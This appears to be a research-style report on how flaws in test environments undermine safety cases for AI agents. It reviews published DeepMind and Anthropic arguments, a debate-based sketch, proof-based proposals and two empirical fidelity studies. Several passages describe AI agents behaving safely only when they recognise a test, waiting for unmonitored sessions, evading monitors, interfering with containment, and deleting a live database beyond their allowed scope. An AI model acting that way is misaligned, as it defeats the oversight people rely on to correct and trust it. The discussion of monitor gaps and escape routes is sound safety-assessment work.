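# Accounting for environment-model error in safety cases for AI agents

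## What is an environment model, and why does an agent's safety case need one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear, rail and aerospace industries have used safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently adopted them. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or controlling devices. Much of the evidence about an agent's safety comes from an environment model, which is a stand-in for the agent's real surroundings on which the safety argument relies. It may be a simulation, an isolated test computer or a written description of the surroundings. (AI researchers also use "model" to mean the AI system itself.) An environment-model error is a difference between the stand-in and the real surroundings that matters to the safety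 claim. Such an error can make the conclusion false even when the test results are accurate.

### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice spread in response to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003), the operators in both cases had safety standards and had not simply ignored danger, but could not show that they had thought it through. Under the older approach, a regulator wrote detailed rules and an operator claimed safety by following them. With a safety case, the operator has to argue that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety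 frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024.

A claim is a statement about the system that could be false, for instance that an agent will not delete customer records. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, analyses, inspections, or a record of past service. The argument explains why this evidence supports that claim. In Kelly's example of an industrial press, the top claim is that the press's control logic has no faults, and the argument splits it into smaller claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support. One of these smaller claims is that, once the press has passed its point of no return, only a component failure can make it close unintentionally. An analysis of possible fault combinations and a set of targeted tests support that claim directly. In practice, the argument tends to be missing.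 Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of analysis and almost no explanation of why the analysis mattered.

A defeater is a specific doubt which, if true, would break a step of the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. This would make the claim false even if the motors, the software and the test flights were all exactly as the safety case describes them, because the air would differ from what the safety case assumes.

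That is why a safety case always applies to a particular setting. The standard British definition, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, ties any finding of safety to one particular use of the system and to "a given operating environment". Kelly writes, "Context-free safety is impossible to argue." Even the safety of a house brick depends on what someone will do with it. Kelly wants a safety case to state which version of the system it covers, where the system's boundaries lie, how long the argument should hold and what it leaves out, such as sabotage. Outside those limits, the argument no longer applies, however good the evidence was.

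### Why agents make this harder

Testers can judge much of the harm a chatbot might do from its text alone, by asking for something dangerous and reading the reply. An agent's output is an action, and its effects depend on the environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies agents' direct effects on their environment and on connected systems as the important difference from earlier generative AI. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, gives the example of resetting a database, which is routine in development and catastrophic in production. The command is the same in both places, so testers can't tell from the command alone whether it was safe.

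Agents also take many actions in sequence, and each action starts from the state the last one left. Suppose that each step in a test environment has an independent 99 per cent chance of matching how the real environment would respond. A 200-step task then has only about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of matching throughout. Many of the mismatches will be harmless. But after the first one, the agent is solving a slightly different problem from the one it would have met in deployment, and its later steps are evidence about that different problem.

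Testing an agent on the live system is a bad idea for the harms that matter most, since finding out whether it would destroy the customer records means giving it the chance to destroy them. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that a supervised field trial exposes the system to real operating conditions but carries direct harm and privacy risks. Trial supervisors normally restrict the agent's authority to reduce those risks, which makes the trial somewhat different from full deployment. Engineers can also wipe a test environment and start again, which they can't do with a working company. Hu and colleagues, for example, build a fresh workspace before every run.

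A safety case for an agent almost always has to rely on a stand-in for the deployment environment, and inferring the agent's real behaviour from that stand-in always carries some risk of error. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) notes that observing an AI system in the lab is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour in other environments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some faults, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

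### Three kinds of environment model

A simulator is software that imitates how real surroundings respond to the agent's actions. For example, the open-source driving simulator CARLA generates streets, weather and sensor readings, and a driving system steers through them without a real car or pedestrian. The driving system encounters only what programmers chose to represent.

A sandbox is a bounded test environment, often running real software, that is meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside. *SABER* is one. Each of its 716 tasks puts an agent inside a Docker container, a sealed-off package of software, together with a project's source code, configuration files and version history. The commands are real and their effects persist, but only inside the container. (Usage is loose. Singh and colleagues observe that AI researchers also say "sandbox" for simulators and supervised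 trials, and complain that the shared name gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence.)

An assumed world model is a description of the surroundings, in mathematics or prose, that an argument takes as given and nobody runs as a program. The phrase "current wind conditions" in the drone's safety case is an example. Such descriptions are usually false if read literally, but that alone doesn't disqualify them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are untrue but "true enough" to bring out the structure that matters. They want the safety case to list its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. A rough description of the wind may be good enough for a flight over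 an empty field but not for one over a crowd.

A single test often mixes all three: real software in a sandbox, a simulated version of some outside service, and a page of prose about who will hold which permissions. Singh and colleagues offer a way to write down what such a test establishes. The test shows that system U has property P over the scenarios that the testers actually ran. The deployment claim D is a separate statement, and P supports D only to the extent that a set of assumptions Λ allows. They sort the assumptions into six groups:

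- fidelity, whether the represented parts of the world behave as the real ones do
- coverage, which events and attackers the scenarios included
- observability, whether the monitors could see what mattered
- containment, how much harm the test itself could do
- transfer, why the results should carry over to the target setting
- governance, who reviews the records and how they enter the decision

In this formulation, a run of clean test results is a fact about P. Environment-model error falls under Λ, so more clean results of the same kind do not reduce it.

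### A coding agent and its test copy

A hypothetical software company wants a coding agent to edit its product and deploy the changes to customers without a person approving each one. Barrett and colleagues tried out their method on a similar case, a fictional robotics firm that wants an agent to write code for robots working beside people. The software company's engineers copy its repository, the store of source code and its history, into a sandbox. They give the agent several hundred tasks of the kind their own staff handle, and it finishes them without a single destructive action. The safety case then claims that the agent will not destroy or expose customer data in operation, with these runs as the evidence. The argument depends on the copy resembling the live system in every way that matters to the claim.

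*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that when an agent scores well on a benchmark, deployers naturally assume that it is ready for real use. If it is not, the company has a false clearance, which is a pass in the test environment for a property that then fails in deployment. A poor copy of the deployment environment sometimes also makes a harmless agent look dangerous, which costs the company money and delays its work but does not lose anyone's data. The copy can produce a false clearance in five ways.

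**The environment model responds unrealistically.** The engineers cannot let test runs charge real credit cards, so the sandbox contains a dummy payment service that accepts every request immediately. The live service is slow on busy days and sometimes reports a failure after it has taken the money. The agent's habit of retrying whatever fails, which is harmless in the sandbox, therefore bills customers twice in production. This sort of error often comes from caution. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbox fakes network services to prevent real damage.

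**It omits situations.** Everything in the copy behaves correctly, but the copy lacks something that the real environment contains. For example, the agent deletes a database table that no code in the repository uses, but a monthly invoicing job that another team keeps elsewhere reads that table. Even ten thousand more runs in the same copy would not reveal the problem, because the copy does not include the invoicing job. *SABER*'s stated limitations are of this type, since it leaves out cloud permissions, access by several users at once and long-running services.

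**The sandbox's actual boundary can differ from the assumed one.** The engineers copied configuration files that include a password that still works on the live system. They believe that the sandbox contains the agent, but it doesn't, so the test can cause the harm it was supposed to rule out. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a real case from April 2026, in which an agent with broad access tokens reached outside a startup's staging environment, a rehearsal copy of its service, and deleted the live database and its backups. The boundary described in a safety case can also be wrong. One question Barrett and colleagues would ask about any safety case is whether it holds together only because its writers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A safety case that covers the repository but leaves out the deployment machinery would have this flaw.

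**The agent behaves differently because it recognises the test.** The copy has customers with names like "Test User 4", and its last recorded change dates from the day the engineers made the copy. The agent notices these signs and asks for confirmation before every deletion, but it stops asking in the live repository. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is or may be in a test, turns trivial differences into serious ones. Stale dates, which no engineer would list as a safety hazard, become one when the agent's conduct depends on them. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much evaluation awareness from Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the system's alignment.

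**The world changes after the test.** The copy is accurate on the day of the test, but four months later the company moves to a cloud provider where deleting a storage volume also deletes its backups. An action that the tests correctly showed to be recoverable no longer is. The agent also changes the software it works on, and after a few hundred deployed edits the tested copy describes a product that no longer exists. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for a closely related reason. Engineers in other fields maintain a safety case from early development until the system is retired, while AI safety cases have mostly been written to justify a single decision to deploy.

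### Why compare this with banking

Banks have spent decades using models they know to be imperfect to grant loans, value what they own and work out how much capital to hold against losses. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a US regulator's version of a 2011 text, defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on model outputs that are incorrect or misused. A model may contain errors, or a sound model may be used outside the environment it was designed for, sometimes by choice and sometimes because markets or customers have changed. A safety case that rests on a test copy is open to both problems. The guidance also says that "models are never perfect", so a bank has to show that it understands its model's inaccuracy and is accounting for it. US regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026 but kept this expectation.

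## Where do published safety arguments depend on assumptions about the environment?

Published safety arguments for AI agents tend to cover the agent in much more detail than the environment it will work in. But even a claim that seems to be only about the agent, such as that it can't evade its overseers, depends on how good those overseers are. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published an argument about a system they had already deployed, and two groups of researchers have outlined arguments that developers might make in future. All four contain at least one step that holds only if some description of the environment is accurate.

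### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), presents a safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), reviews that safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim for them at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

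The top claim is that the AI system "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its goals conflicted with its developer's. Two premises support it:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned system would need both top human-level stealth (skill at acting without its overseers noticing) and at least basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge).
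- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The evidence for the premise about Gemini comes from proxy tasks, small staged exercises that stand in for real scheming. Five test stealth. In one, the system has to do something subversive and then remove the traces, and in another it has to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it. Another eleven test situational awareness, but nine of these require the system to notice the same thing, that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimate that the eleven amount to about three distinct tests.

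The reviewers accept Gemini's poor results on these tasks as moderate support for the narrow claim that it doesn't reliably show the behaviours the tasks measure. They found only weak support for the more important claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness it would need in deployment. The awareness tasks mostly put an agent on a Linux machine for a single session. An agent deployed inside a company, by contrast, may keep a memory for months, read internal documents and receive long prompts that describe its situation.

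The premise about what severe harm requires also depends on the environment, though less obviously. DeepMind set the threshold at top human-level stealth. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. That reasoning depends on how well code review, permissions and monitoring work at Google. DeepMind's diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion.

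The reviewers also had no description of the environment to check the claim against. DeepMind wrote that the case covers "internal deployment" but did not define the term. It could mean some teams at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and is responsible for Search, Android and Chrome. DeepMind did not supply a model of the system the case covers either, so the reviewers built one. It has eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve work, the software that assembles prompts, the agent's memory, its tools, the monitors and the logs. DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of these components, the language model at the core.

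The other ten can supply what the language model lacks. An agent with poor situational awareness doesn't have to work out where it is if its prompt contains the network layout. An agent with little stealth can still do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless to the monitor. So the level of ability that is dangerous depends on the deployment, and a careless enough deployment could lower it below any level DeepMind tested for.

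The reviewers' counter-examples to the premise about oversight are software failures that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only someone with access to a privileged channel and a failure of the ordinary controls.

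Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was too small to count as severe harm. DeepMind never defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which for money is a loss above $1 billion from a single incident. Both cases were also accidents, and most of DeepMind's text is about deliberate scheming. DeepMind could respond by narrowing its top claim to harm through scheming, as the reviewers recommend. CrowdStrike would still be a problem for the narrower claim, because it is evidence that a single bad change can be enough to cause severe harm. An agent that has to get only one change past its reviewers needs far less stealth than one that has to deceive them for months.

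The reviewers list twenty defeaters and label ten of them as already noted by DeepMind, including that its tasks might be too specific and that overseers might watch AI systems less closely than they watch people. DeepMind didn't estimate how much risk each of those ten leaves, or explain why that risk is acceptable. The reviewers still call the safety case unusually explicit for the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. That standard is harsh for a research paper, but DeepMind did cite the safety case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the public document that describes the system.

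### Anthropic's reports on Claude at work inside the company

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, gives more detail about the deployment. It covers Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily for research, model training and security work, sometimes with no human operator. Its top-level claim is that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk of Opus 4.6 contributing significantly to a later catastrophe through its own actions, such as falsifying safety research or planting weaknesses in code. When Anthropic piloted the format in 2025, it said it preferred the name "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had met any predetermined level of risk. The report still has the structure of a safety case, and METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed two versions of it.

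Anthropic supports the top claim with four others. It argues that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a system that consistently pursues dangerous goals, that its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from an assessment like that one. It adds that the system's limited ability to reason unseen and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult while monitoring and security are in place.

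The claim about training methods draws on experience with earlier Claude systems. People have used them widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, and Anthropic thinks warning signs would have surfaced by now if any of them had been pursuing its own goals. Past deployments are the environment model here, and in one way they are the best available, because nobody had to build a copy of the environment. But they support a conclusion only about a similar system doing similar work where Anthropic could see what happened. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't use this kind of argument to clear all its future systems in advance, and that it knows less about how outside customers use Claude than about how its own staff do.

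Anthropic says evaluation awareness is the biggest challenge for the assessment and concedes that many of its tests are recognisably unrealistic. To address this, its staff put the real prompt and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into many of the test scenarios. They based other scenarios on actual high-stakes work inside the company, although so far only on paragraph-long descriptions. They filtered out messages that looked artificial and generated new ones. They also intervened inside the network to weaken signals that could lead the system to believe it was in a test, and ran most of the important evaluations with and without this intervention. These measures, together with records of real pilot use, persuaded Anthropic that it was managing the problem adequately "at the current level of capability".

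That is much more support than DeepMind offered for the corresponding step, because some of the test material comes from the environment the claim is about. But Anthropic knows of no way to rule out bad behaviour in situations it didn't test, so it assumes that some rare bad behaviour may exist and relies on its safeguards to deal with it. Much of the argument therefore depends on monitoring, and whether the monitors are running, and what they cover, are also facts about the environment.

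SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent under constant monitoring can finish a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a system with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught. It acknowledges that monitoring in real use is not always so consistent, but argues that enough settings are monitored, and varied enough ones, that a system trying to hide a consistent goal would probably be caught.

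How well that answer works depends on whether a misaligned agent can tell which sessions are monitored. If monitors watch 90 per cent of sessions, an agent that can't tell which will get caught sooner or later, but one that can tell can wait for the other 10 per cent, and the monitoring gives little protection. Anthropic would therefore need evidence about where the gaps are and whether an agent could find them, as well as how large they are.

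Anthropic's next company-wide report, published in August 2026, provided some evidence about the gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. In one incident involving a permissions bypass, Anthropic could not confirm part of its own account because it had no monitoring record to check.

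Another disclosure concerned the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

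The missing filters were a safeguard against misuse by people, and their absence is not evidence that Claude sabotaged anything. It matters to the sabotage argument because that argument also assumes safeguards are switched on. For eleven months, any safety case that listed the filters as active on all traffic would have contained a false statement about the environment. The logs that might have revealed the problem were missing too, which made this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several supposedly separate checks.

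A report like this also goes out of date quickly. The August report described the situation on 15 July 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's most capable system at that time was used only internally, and Claude Opus 5 had not yet been released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview usefully includes a section on observations that could change the company's assessment. Readers can check for these observations as the environment changes.

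### A sketch that relies on an offline datacentre

Both companies described workplaces they already had, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, were free to design one. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out an argument that a developer might one day make about a somewhat superhuman AI system doing AI research inside its own company. The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes, for instance by producing false results.

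The developer would train the system through debate, in which one copy argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a simulated human judge decides. If honesty is the best strategy in this game and training finds it, the system should give wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases. Training would continue during deployment to stop the error rate drifting upwards. These steps concern the agent, but the last step, from "rarely wrong" to "safe", depends on the environment, because it requires that a small number of errors can't do much damage. A setting that meets this requirement is called low-stakes.

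The paper bounds the system's total loss compared with an aligned system. Let ρ be a bound on how much worse a single decision can be than the right one, k the delay before retraining corrects the system, and T the length of the deployment. With a perfect training signal, the total loss is at most of order ρk√T. If debate training leaves a residual error rate ε′, the bound becomes ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term grows in proportion to T, so it dominates over a long deployment. Both terms contain ρ, which depends mainly on the environment. An agent that can reach a live customer database has a much larger ρ than the same agent in an empty sandbox.

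The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection, which is meant to keep ρ small. Researchers send in a question, the agent works for perhaps twelve hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The developer then wipes the datacentre. A second copy of the system talks to staff but can't run code, and it would need a separate safety argument.

The authors treat each remaining error as if a competent adversary had chosen it. They argue that sabotage would require at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't take that many in one run. This conclusion is very sensitive to Z. Suppose that a run has 10,000 actions and the agent goes wrong on one in a thousand, for an average of ten bad actions. If sabotage requires 50 bad actions and the errors occur independently, the chance of reaching 50 is negligible. If the environment contains a shortcut that the developer overlooked,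 so that eight are enough, the chance rises to about 78 per cent, even though the agent is just as honest.

The proposed support for Z is threat modelling, in which experts think through how an attack could work. The authors name several defeaters:

- The agent may improve during deployment and find ways to do the same damage in fewer actions.
- It may slip in misleading but technically true statements over many runs.
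- Staff may not follow the protocol.
- The agent may interfere with the wiping of the datacentre, or separate runs may coordinate without communicating because they come from the same system, so that errors add up across runs.

They also leave open what should count as one "action", which is awkward for an argument that works by counting them.

Containment gets less attention. Buhl and colleagues say that their low-stakes claim assumes "sufficient security in the environment implementation". Their diagram has separate branches for an agent that escapes from the datacentre and for one that smuggles out malicious code, but for simplicity they develop only the branch about false research papers. That is reasonable in a sketch, and they say that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. A developer who wanted to use the argument would have to fill in the other two branches and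 use its agent as the sketch describes. Anthropic did not use Opus 4.6 that way, since the model had a part in model training and security. The low-stakes step would need a new argument for such an agent, no matter how honest debate had made it.

### Proofs relative to a world model

The most ambitious answer to these difficulties is to describe the environment in full and prove that the agent is safe in it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. In its scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The top-level claim is that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model".

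They argue that testing can't give the same assurance, and they give an example in which a change in the environment invalidates good test results. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The old estimate would then no longer apply, even though the car hadn't changed.

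A proof has the same weakness if the world model leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can. If the world model for the software company's coding agent contained only the repository, a verifier could correctly prove that deleting the table behind the monthly invoices was harmless. The paper mentions similar real cases, in which attackers broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs about the software did not cover.

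So the main objection is that a proof is only as good as its world model, and that the world may be too complicated for anyone to write a good enough one. The authors take up the point about complexity themselves. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. (This ε measures the world model's errors, where the one in the debate sketch measured the agent's.)

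The formula is correct, but it shows that the proof contributes little once the world model is in doubt. With ε at one in a thousand and a task of 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 37 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, ε has to be about one in 100,000. The proof can't establish ε, which has to come from comparing the world model with the world. A fixed ε is also optimistic for a capable agent, which may search hard for a high-scoring plan and end up favouring plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that safety specifications tend to fail when a system optimises against them.

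They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans is predictable enough to model. This seems the weakest of their replies. CrowdStrike's engineers did enormous damage by accident, so serious harm doesn't require a plan. Even when it does, the agent needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the agent might take.

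Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. DeepMind's case supports this, because its reviewers spent part of their four person-months reconstructing an environment that the developer had never described. With an explicit world model, they could have started by checking whether it was accurate.

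The paper ranks ways of building world models by how much safety each would offer if it worked. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The paper accepts that people are too complex for the stricter levels, and suggests specifying a set of things a person might do and making the proof hold for all of them. This is safe but restrictive. If the world model has to allow for an unseen job that reads any table, the verifier will never let the coding agent delete one.

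That makes the approach most promising where engineers control the surroundings or can describe them narrowly. The paper's nearer-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and chips that work only in permitted places. For open-ended work, the paper recommends monitoring the system in operation for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup to take over if it is. It also recommends limiting how long an approval lasts before the system must be verified again. The paper predicts that automated theorem proving will make verification much less work, but this helps only with the proof and does not reduce ε. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepMind and Anthropic relied on tests and assumptions about oversight rather than proofs of this kind.

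The table compares the four arguments by what each takes for granted about the environment.

| Argument | What it assumes about the environment | Is the assumption stated? | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proxy tasks reflect real deployment, and ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs | Partly. Both appear as claims, but "internal deployment" has no definition | Barely. Barrett and colleagues found weak support for the step from tasks to deployment and only assertion about oversight |
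| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests resemble real internal use, and monitoring covers enough of that use | Yes, with several limits admitted | Partly, through more realistic tests and data from pilot use. Later disclosures revealed gaps in monitoring |
| The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues | The datacentre stays sealed, wiping it works, and sabotage takes many bad actions | Yes | No. The deployment is hypothetical, and the sketch leaves the escape branch undeveloped |
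| Proofs of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose | The world model covers every relevant effect, or its error has a known bound | Yes, by design | Not by the proof itself. Monitoring during operation would have to do it |

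## How well do results from test environments hold up in deployment?

Unlike those four arguments, two studies published in the summer of 2026 compared test results with what the same system later did in the same situation. Researchers at Imperial College London ran the same tasks in a simulated smart home and a real one. OpenAI forecast how often its new chat systems would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real traffic. In both studies, some results matched almost perfectly and others were badly wrong.

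### A simulated lamp and a real one

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how often scenarios that pass in a simulator also pass on real devices. They ran each scenario once in SimuHome, an existing smart-home simulator, and once in a real home that runs on Home Assistant, a home-automation program. They graded both runs against the same property, such as the lamp being off 100 milliseconds after the command. In the real home, they used a camera to judge whether the property held. Before each session, they checked that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one by a wide margin. They discarded sessions in which it couldn't, including one early session spoiled by dusk and another by midday light. If the evidence for a trial was missing or unreliable, they recorded the verdict as "abstain".

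They define two measures. V_Q is the verdict in the environment that issues the clearance (here the simulator), and V_T is the verdict in the target environment:

- Verdict fidelity: VF = Pr[V_Q = V_T]
- False clearance risk: FCR = Pr[V_T = fail | V_Q = pass]

A simulator can have high verdict fidelity and still have a high false clearance risk. Suppose an agent fails 90 of 100 scenarios in the simulator and passes the other ten. On the real device, it fails the same 90 and five of the ten it had passed. The simulator's verdict fidelity is 95 per cent, but its false clearance risk is 50 per cent. A safety case relies on the passes, so it needs the false clearance risk. Neither measure includes abstentions, but Zhan and colleagues report how many there were. Otherwise, an audit could discard every trial that was hard to observe and show near-perfect agreement.

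The simulator passed all 240 of the main light trials. On the real lamps, the result depended on what counted as success:

| What counted as success | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The command's report that it had finished was correct at that moment | 240 |
| The home software showed the new state at the time of the check | 20 |
| The camera saw the new state at the time of the check | 42 |
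| The lamp was in the right state once everything had settled | 0 |

These verdicts differ because a real lamp takes time to switch off. The command has to reach the lamp, the lamp has to dim, and the software has to update its record, all at different moments. The team checked the lamps after various short delays, some as short as a twentieth of a second. All the failures on camera were lamps that were still lit after an "off" command. There would have been fewer than 42 failures (17.5 per cent) with longer delays, so this figure is not the rate at which smart lamps fail in general.

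The researchers used lamps because a lamp that goes out a quarter of a second late harms nobody. They are worried about a space heater on a smart plug, where an agent may have only the plug's reported state to rely on. Timing matters whenever an agent's next action depends on its last one. If the software company's coding agent starts a backup, reads that the backup is complete and deletes the original, the outcome depends on the state of the backup at the moment of deletion. This agent would pass every test in a sandbox where backups finish instantly.

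The simulator predicted the final state correctly in all 240 trials, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of a little over 1 per cent. That figure also assumes independent trials, and these weren't independent because they switched the same lamps repeatedly. The pattern also held when an AI agent planned the actions. In 32 such runs, the camera detected 12 failures, all on "off" commands, but every lamp still settled in the correct state.

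The team then tried to predict which passes would fail. Their risk profile sorts trials into classes by the property checked, the direction of the switch and the route the command takes through the home. For a class with n simulator passes, of which k failed on the real device, it predicts a failure rate of (k + ½)/(n + 1). The added halves keep a class with no failures from getting a forecast of exactly zero. They froze the profile and applied it to a route they had never measured on physical devices, in which a door sensor switches on a lamp. (On this route the passes came from the real home software running with virtual devices, and not from SimuHome.)

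The forecasts were compared by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In the first three sessions, which had 36 trials, the profile scored 0.111, compared with 0.191 for trusting the pass and 0.162 for a forecast that used only the route and the delay. In eight later sessions, which had 96 trials and used curtains to control the light, the profile scored 0.088, compared with 0.317 for trusting the pass and 0.200 for route and delay.

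But a simpler method, a lookup table of how long each device had taken to respond to each command, did better still in the later sessions. It scored 0.034 and beat the profile in seven of the eight. In the earlier sessions, under natural light, it scored 0.164, worse than the profile. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the table works best when conditions are stable and that the profile copes better when they change. That is plausible, but three sessions are too few to establish it. The eight later sessions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because six of them produced identical outcomes. It is safer to conclude that in steady conditions either forecast was much better than assuming that the test pass would hold in the home, and that both forecasts needed measurements from the real home.

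The testbed was very narrow. All the evidence on prediction comes from one home and one held-out route. The basic audit was repeated at two other sites, an office and a second home, and found no false clearances in 200 trials on reported or settled state. The switches at those sites update the reported state only after the device confirms the change, so the reported state could not change before the device did. The cameras there couldn't time events under a second, so the short-delay visual checks ended in abstentions. A false clearance rate measured in one house is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another. A second simulator didn't help, because it never disagreed with the first where both gave a verdict.

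### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI's study covers far more ground, though mostly conversation and not physical action. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their environment model is the previous system's real traffic, and the method has five steps:

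1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current system and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased system write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using a fixed grading procedure, and treat that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

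Because the conversations are real, the systems also suspected a test about as rarely as they did in production.

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a given kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which reuse prompts that had previously provoked bad behaviour. Among cases that both methods covered and where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 (92 per cent) and the older evaluations in 7 of 13 (54 per cent). With smaller changes included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. Three of the older evaluations' six misses on the larger changes concerned extremist content, where they had found no failures in any release and so failed to detect a change rather than predicting the wrong direction.

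The results did not support the main preregistered hypothesis that the simulation would forecast rates for GPT-5.4 better than assuming last period's rates would continue. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. That breakdown would not help someone deciding whether to release a system, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

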